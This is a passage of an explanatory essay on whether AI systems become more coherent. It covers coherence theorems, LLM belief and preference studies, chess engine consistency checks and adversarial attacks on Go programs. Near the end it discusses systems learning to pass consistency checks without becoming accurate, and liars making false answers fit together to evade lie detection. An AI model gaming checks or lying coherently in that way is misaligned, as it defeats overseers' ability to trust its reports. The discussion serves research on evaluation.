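The limit is tight on easy questions but very loose on hard ones. No forecaster can expect a Brier score better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, so the limit stays at 71 points however capable the forecaster is. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market forecasts, the models' Brier scores of about 0.2 allow a typical gap of 63 points, and some models were far more coherent than others.

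Someone who knew the true chances could set a much tighter limit on incoherence. If a model's probabilities for heads and tails were each typically within one percentage point of the true chances, their total would typically be within two points of 100%. So a nearly ideal forecaster would be nearly coherent even on hard questions, but we can't confirm from the Brier score alone that a forecaster is nearly ideal.

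This argument applies only to beliefs. A preference for onion pizza can't be more or less accurate, as a belief can, so greater accuracy doesn't directly limit how incoherent a system's preferences can be.

### What the theorems leave out

Supporters of the argument about preferences often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the cited theorems and finds that none of them proves this.

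The most famous is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. By this theorem, an agent's choices between gambles maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
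- **Independence:** an agent that prefers X to Y still does if each is combined with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, connects expected utility with avoiding bad strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

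Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference after the dollar is added, because the two things are too hard to compare. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it can't be maximising expected utility.

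There is a money pump for this agent too. It might swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they leave it a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. It has no preference between those two, so it loses nothing by following this policy.

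Another proposal is to trade only for something strictly better than what the agent already has. This also prevents the loss, but it can make the agent miss a gain. If someone offers to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, the agent would refuse the first trade and never get the dollar.

Gustafsson argues that a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, which would rule out Thornley's policy because the policy depends on past choices. This may be a good argument about what rationality requires, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI, since an AI could easily remember what it had turned down.

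Commenters on Thornley's post raised other objections:

- An agent that follows the policy for long enough may come to look as if it had complete preferences, because its earlier choices settle its later ones. Thornley accepted that this needed more thought. Another commenter replied that choosing the album in one series of trades doesn't reveal what the agent would do in a simple choice between the egg and the album.
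- Remembering every rejected option uses memory, which the agent might be able to put to better use.
- It is hard to think of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One suggestion was an AI that learns to imitate human values, which may themselves be incomplete. Another was an AI that takes a default action whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation.

Thornley is right that an agent can have incomplete preferences without accepting sure losses. The pizza customer, whose preferences are cyclic, could also avoid paying the penny by following Thornley's policy, but only by keeping the mushroom slice when they would rather have pineapple. So there is real pressure against cyclic preferences, but the pressure against incomplete ones may be weak or absent.

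### Coherent behaviour without a goal

Even an agent that maximises expected utility may not have a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. If h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

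An agent gets the highest possible utility at every step if its utility function rewards whatever it does. By this standard, a robot that twitches constantly is coherent, and so is an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", though neither seems likely to try to take over the world.

This works because the utility function can depend on the whole history of events. A customer who pays a penny to go from mushroom to pineapple to onion and back to mushroom might simply enjoy that sequence of swaps. The money pump shows that the customer is incoherent only if they care about which slice they end up with and how much money they have.

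In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence makes some kinds of behaviour more likely, even though it doesn't logically rule any out. The argument depends on whether behaviour fits the preferences an agent actually has. In one example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. Someone could invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the assistant wants to save the user money, it has a reason to change.

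The assistant's developers have a reason to change it too, and a competitor's assistant that doesn't waste money may replace it. Grace expects such changes to make an agent's existing preferences less conflicted, rather than give it a strange new preference for one exact sequence of events. A less conflicted agent wastes less effort and pursues its aims more effectively, so the pressure towards coherence probably also makes agents somewhat more goal-directed.

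Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. The pressure hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although developers can change software much faster than evolution changes people. The argument is also weak for a system that has tendencies to behave in certain ways but nothing like preferences inside it.

I think Shah is right about what the theorems imply and Grace is right about what developers are likely to build. We therefore can't work out from mathematics alone how coherent AI systems' goals will become, because that depends on training and competition.

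### Full coherence takes too much computation

An agent that wanted to be fully coherent would find it very hard to check whether its probabilities were. Twenty yes-or-no statements can be true or false in about a million combinations, and 300 statements have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Logical relations between the statements rule out some combinations. The agent's probabilities are coherent only if 100% can be spread over the remaining combinations so that, for each statement, the combinations in which it is true add up to the probability the agent gave it. Checking this is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

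Many practical cases are much easier. Andrews and Sarkar could measure coherence exactly because their 14 events depended on only four possible outcomes. But a model can assign probabilities to an enormous number of statements, and the logical relations between them may be unknown. A mathematician who hasn't noticed that one conjecture implies another could easily think the first more likely than the second.

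Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) studied an ideal version of this problem in *Logical Induction*. They described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more theorems. The statements work like shares in a market, with probabilities as prices. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

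The algorithm's probabilities become fully coherent only after infinitely many steps. Before then, they may contradict each other. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Still, it shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can remove the incoherence that is easy to exploit without ever becoming fully coherent. This is a more realistic expectation for a very capable AI than perfect coherence.

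### Do smarter systems behave less coherently?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently, which is the opposite of the usual argument. People are the most intelligent animals, but they change their goals and often undermine their own plans. More intelligent systems are usually more complex, and it may be harder to make all their parts work towards a single goal.

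"Coherence" here means how well a single, fixed set of goals explains an agent's behaviour, which is a broader idea than obeying the rules of probability or expected utility. A twitching robot could be perfectly coherent by Shah's definition, but few people would call it coherent in the sense used here.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of 14 researchers, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 animals and other organisms, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each saw the list in a random order.

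Within each group of living creatures, organisations and machine learning models, the smarter ones were ranked less coherent on average. The raters also judged machine learning models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this difference, because greater intelligence persists only if it helps an animal survive and reproduce.

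The survey is very weak evidence about AI. It measured the opinions of 11 raters from similar backgrounds, who largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The instructions described coherence in three ways, including how well a single utility function explains the behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself, so the raters may have been answering different questions. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may find intelligent behaviour harder to understand. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do many more things whose purpose people can't see.

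Comparing different entities also doesn't show how a single entity would change if it became more intelligent. Even if crows are less coherent than sea anemones, making a particular AI more intelligent might still make it more coherent.

Less coherent systems aren't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90% to 50%, effective capability still rises from 9 to 50. Jakub makes a related criticism in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, arguing that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is.

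Hägele and colleagues later measured AI models' errors instead of relying on opinions, and found that the effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on the task. Their results don't support a general rise or fall in coherence as capability increases.

### Are larger models' beliefs more coherent?

At least among fairly small models, larger ones seem to update their beliefs more coherently. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* using short texts in which someone reveals a preference. In one, a person whose favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen says, "I prefer reading social observers."

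Suppose a model assigns a sentence four times as high a probability if the writer is an Austen fan as if the writer is a Shakespeare fan. By Bayes' theorem, reading the sentence should multiply the model's odds that the writer is an Austen fan by four. If the odds were 1 to 2 before, they should become 2 to 1. If they rise only to 1 to 1, the model has updated in the right direction but not far enough.

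Imran and colleagues measured the probabilities of the words in separate runs and calculated two numbers for each example:

expected update = log( P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare) )

observed update = log(odds after the evidence) − log(odds before it).

Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and conversation. The expected update comes from the model's own probabilities, so a model can score well even if it is wrong about what Austen fans like. The gradient in the table below shows how large the observed updates tended to be relative to the expected ones. A perfectly coherent model would have a coefficient of 1 and a gradient of 1.

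| Smaller and larger model | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 0.1 and 1.6 billion weights | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia, 0.2 and 12 billion | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3, 1.7 and 10 billion | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3, 1.2 and 8 billion | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
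| Qwen2.5, 3 and 15 billion | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

Across all models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and a set of very hard maths problems. The relation was positive but not statistically significant for the other two benchmarks and for the number of training steps in the Pythia family. Since larger models also tend to score higher on benchmarks, these results can't separate the effect of size from that of capability.

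The correlation coefficient can be high even when the updates are much too small, because it ignores their overall size. With a gradient of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten typically multiplies them by only about three. Measured by the gradient, even the best model in the table is far from coherent.

The choice of measure may also explain why Fluri and colleagues found so little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the size of the errors, which Imran and colleagues suggest can penalise models for making more confident predictions. But the two studies used very different models. Imran and colleagues tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none had more than about 15 billion weights.

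Word probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief here too. The test compares texts that mention the author first with texts that mention the preference first. People may write these two kinds of text in different situations, so even a perfect text predictor's probabilities wouldn't necessarily satisfy Bayes' theorem on this test.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, instead of word probabilities. The probes estimated whether each of 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, treated a statement as true, false or neither. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

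The researchers then tested conditional statements of the form "Given x, P", where P is something the model believes and x is something it doesn't reject. In the logic they used, such a statement is neither true nor false if x is false. If x has a 10% chance of being false, "Given x, P" must have at least a 10% chance of being neither. This is one of four such rules, and no more than 0.21% of pairs obeyed all four in any test.

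However, the probabilities were usually close to coherent. Making them fully coherent typically required adjusting each probability by 1.5 points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. Exact coherence is a very strict test, because when a model is nearly certain of the statements involved, a difference of less than a point can break a rule. The probes may also have caused some of the incoherence, since the researchers used different ones for simple and conditional statements, and one alternative type of probe gave less coherent results.

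The difference between subjects fits the argument from accuracy. The medical facts are more specialised and the word meanings more ambiguous than the clear-cut facts about cities, so they leave more room for error and therefore for incoherence.

Dies and colleagues focused mainly on stability, the share of statements that leave the model's belief in a given proposition above a threshold. For instance, a model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable than its belief about Paris. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

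Stability had no consistent relationship with model size across families and subjects, although in some families the smallest model was the least stable. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs tended to change more when a user challenged them, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11.

This study shows that larger models don't reliably hold their beliefs more firmly, and that small departures from coherence are normal at every size tested. That doesn't contradict Imran and colleagues' finding that larger models update more coherently, because stability is different from coherence. A coherent reasoner should give up a belief when the evidence goes against it.

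### Are larger models' preferences more coherent?

The main evidence on preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). As Imran and colleagues summarise it, larger models had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also chose between options more decisively and consistently, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign that the models' preferences are more complete.

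Fewer circles could simply mean less random variation. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options but reverses each comparison by mistake with probability e. The chance that its three choices form a circle is then

e(1 − e).

A model that chooses at random produces a circle 25% of the time. A model that makes a mistake in 10% of comparisons produces one 9% of the time, and a model that makes a mistake in 1% produces one 1% of the time. Larger models might therefore appear more coherent because they choose more reliably, even if their underlying preferences are no more coherent than those of smaller models.

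Transitive choices don't necessarily express values, either. A model that always picked the alphabetically first option would choose transitively, much like Shah's agent that prefers actions starting with "A". To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the choices stay the same when they reword the options.

Decisiveness is also a weak sign of completeness. An agent with a preferential gap between two options still has to choose one when pressed, and it might choose the same one every time out of habit. Thornley's test is more informative. If a model has no clear preference between funding a library and funding a clinic, researchers could add a few books to the library, or a few medicines to the clinic, and see whether either addition produces a clear preference. If neither does, the model probably has a preferential gap, however decisively it answers other questions.

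## What do systems that already beat humans show, and how far do the trends extend?

Chess engines beat every human player but still contradict themselves in ways an amateur can spot. Letting an engine search further makes these contradictions rarer, but only slowly. It is much less clear what will happen with general-purpose AI, because it lacks the fixed rules and clear winners that chess has.

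### Four checks on a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, and its search applies the network to positions that could follow. In the main tests, Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The evaluation runs from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win).

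The rules of chess provide four checks:

- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning.
- **Recommended moves:** the evaluation should stay about the same after the move that the engine rates best.
- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap positions and everything else is adjusted to match, the player to move has the same chances as before.
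- **Board transformations:** without pawns or castling (a special move of the king and a rook), no direction on the board is special, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random for the fourth. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

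| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 in about 180 of the 200,000 positions. A difference of 0.5 is the gap between a certain draw and an even chance of a draw or a win. Board transformations probably look worst partly because the researchers tried seven for each position and recorded the largest difference. Leela ran in a setting that gives almost exactly the same evaluation every time, so randomness doesn't explain the failures.

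One failure comes from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate. Someone who has never played chess can tell that something is wrong, since the best move in a promising position can't throw the game away. Either the position wasn't promising, the second estimate was wrong, or, as in this case, the move was a blunder.

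### How much search would remove the contradictions?

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. They kept the network the same, so the experiment shows the effect of computation spent while answering, not of scale.

| Positions searched | Differences above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
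| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Going from 400 positions to 3,200 is an eightfold increase, but it cut failures only 3 to 6.6 times, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. Fluri and colleagues found that the rates fall in nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which is the mark of a power law. If an eightfold increase in search cuts failures by a factor of r, then

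failure rate ∝ (positions searched)^(−a), where a = log r / log 8.

If r is 3, a is about 0.53, and if r is 6.6, a is about 0.91. Cutting failures a thousandfold would take 1000^(1/a) times as much search, or about 480,000 times as much when r is 3 and 2,000 times as much when r is 6.6. Leela would have to search between about 800,000 and 190 million positions for each evaluation.

These estimates are very rough. The lower one is calculated from the published rates of 0.2% and 0.03%, and the rounding in those rates alone means it could be anywhere from about 500 to 19,000. The higher one depends on where the line starts, and rises from 480,000 to nearly 4 million if the line starts at 100 positions instead of 400.

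The higher estimate also counts differences just above 0.05, and some of those may be legitimate. The likely result becomes clearer as a game goes on, so Fluri and colleagues expect the evaluation to change by about 1/N per move when N moves remain. With 20 moves left, that is a change of 0.05, which more search wouldn't remove.

Chess also differs from most subjects because it could in principle be solved. A search that reached the end of every possible game would evaluate every position correctly, and correct evaluations can't contradict each other. The power law would therefore eventually have to break down, with the engine doing better than it predicts. A forecaster can't reach certainty this way, because no amount of reasoning can determine the result of a future election.

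Playing strength doesn't determine consistency either. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish 15.1. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with rules written by human experts. They gave the second version a much larger search, so that both were about as strong as Leela. On recommended moves, differences above 0.5 occurred in 1.1% of positions for the neural network version and 0.2% for the version with handwritten rules. That advantage disappeared when both searched equally far, so it probably came from the extra search.

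These tests date from 2023. The Stockfish project has since released version 18, whose network has extra inputs for threatened pieces, so current engines may fail at different rates.

### Blind spots in Go

Superhuman programs for the board game Go have had a more serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an opponent trained to exploit KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it, because KataGo detects the threat too late. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

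KataGo's developers added examples of the weakness to its training, but this only partly worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new opponent that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move. They also alternated between training attackers and training a program to resist them, for nine rounds. The resulting program rarely lost to the attacks it had trained against, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search.

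Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and it had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that choose moves the same way it does. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% by combining transformer layers with the kind Go programs usually use.

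Newer programs are stronger but may still have the weakness. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo now has transformer networks that analyse games significantly better. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the champion Ke Jie saying in August 2026 that people can still beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. This is a player's claim and not a controlled test, but it fits what Tseng and colleagues found.

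Some consistency checks would probably miss this weakness. If KataGo rates a doomed group of stones as safe, it will probably rate the mirror image as safe too. Comparing evaluations from one move to the next should work better, because KataGo's evaluation has to drop sharply when the capture becomes obvious. But the check would have to include such a position, and these rarely come up in ordinary games.

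### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers have found links between consistency and accuracy, in forecasting and other fields, only on questions whose answers people knew or soon learned. Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that the link will also hold for better forecasters and more distant events. Researchers could test this on increasingly hard questions, as long as those questions had reliable answers.

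Reliable answers for grading models are becoming difficult to get. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra had been right in each case.

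Mistakes like these can reverse a comparison between models. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 50 problems, a model that solves all 50 correctly will score 90%, while one that makes the same five mistakes as the experts will score 100%. If the first model is also more consistent, consistency will seem to go with lower accuracy.

The experts found their errors only because Astra disagreed with them. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to look again.

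Physics tests have had this problem more widely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded models' answers found broken evaluations, and that models had nearly reached the top of leading benchmarks.

These new tests provide only a little evidence about consistency. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with web access and once without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of 50 problems (92%) in each run, but only two of its four failures were the same, so its result changed on four problems. On one of those four, it copied the starting data from a related paper instead of using the data in the question. Because web access differed between the two runs, these changes aren't a clean measure of run-to-run consistency.

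Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 63 problems based on published results and 43 in which the theoretical conditions had changed. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 68% on the first set and from 19% to 74% on the second, which the models answered without outside sources. The wider range suggests that some models can reproduce a known result much better than they can adapt it. These scores measure accuracy, whereas a consistency test would pair each original problem with a changed version and check whether the model's two answers differ as the theory requires.

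### Errors that all the answers share

If one false belief affects every related answer, the answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. For example, Chandra and colleagues saw the model GLM 5.3 make a sign error early in a set of linked problems about electrons in materials and carry it into the later problems.

Comparing different models' answers doesn't always reveal errors. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas from the same published paper, which are valid only in five dimensions.

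The usual reply is to use many kinds of checks. In physics, for example, a researcher could check a formula's units and whether it gives the known answer in a simpler special case. This helps only up to a point. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors, 100 of which no available check can detect, and each check catches half of the detectable errors that remain. After ten checks, about 101 errors are left, including the 100 undetectable ones.

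### When most models pass

Checks also become less informative as models improve. If one model fails 10% of checks and another fails 20%, about 200 checks on each are usually enough to tell which is more consistent. If they fail 1% and 2%, it takes about 2,300 on each. A model that passes all of 3,000 random checks could still fail about one in a thousand.

Researchers can search for failures instead of waiting to come across them. For the board transformation check, Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random chess positions and kept those that produced the largest contradictions. They then swapped pieces between these positions, made small random changes, and repeated the process for up to 20 rounds. In three runs, this search found differences above 0.5 in 0.2–0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% for random sampling.

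They found a similar effect with a language model trained to predict whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions. Finding that fact required looking at the model's internal activity, which outsiders often can't do with commercial models.

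Testers could also use harder checks. Fluri and colleagues suggest that testers may eventually need rules that usually hold but have exceptions, with people or trustworthy models reviewing each apparent failure. This would find more mistakes, but it partly brings back the original problem, because human experts may not be able to tell a real contradiction from a faulty check when the question is beyond them.

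### Learning to look consistent

A capable system could also learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. Fluri and colleagues produced a simple version of this by telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Its rate of strong violations on the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The rate rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule, although the researchers don't consider the last increase significant.

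As with ArbitrageForecaster, the gain on one check didn't carry over to the others. This makes it easier to catch a model that has learned only the checks it was trained on. If testers keep some kinds of checks out of training and write new questions for every test, such a model should do noticeably worse on the checks it hasn't seen.

New consistency checks wouldn't expose a system that understood the rules well enough to make any set of false answers fit together. Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks could help detect lying, assuming that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. A liar has to work out what each false answer implies for the others, while an honest system can just report what it believes. But this extra work gets easier as systems become more capable, and any general pressure towards coherence would also help false answers fit together.

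Consistency checks can also fail when a prediction affects what happens. Suppose depositors trust an AI's forecasts about their bank. If it forecasts a 5% chance of a bank run, they leave their money in the bank, and the forecast is about right. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, and that forecast is about right too. Two copies of the system could give these two answers to the same question, and either would be accurate if published. A consistency check would count this as a contradiction because it assumes that the question has one true answer regardless of the forecast.

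### Forecasts that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues' 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028 could help test whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions that resolve in or before 2028, using prompts that included examples and topics such as Brazil and the NBA. It then turned these into groups of related questions, and another step removed groups without the intended logical relation.

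A good test would be for researchers to record many models' forecasts now, measure their consistency, and use it to publish a prediction of which models will be most accurate. They could then compare that prediction with the models' Brier scores once the answers are known. If the more consistent models forecast better, consistency would have given useful information years before anyone could measure accuracy. If they didn't, the correlations found on questions about the next few months would be a poor guide to longer forecasts.

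The number of models matters more than the number of checks. With 30 independent forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.3 to 0.8. A single surprise, such as a war or a financial crisis, could also decide many of the questions and favour whichever models happened to be pessimistic.

The forecasts should also be made at about the same time, so that no model benefits from later news. Because the questions are public, developers could train later models on them. Adding new questions each year would reduce that problem and show whether the link between consistency and accuracy weakens as forecasters improve.
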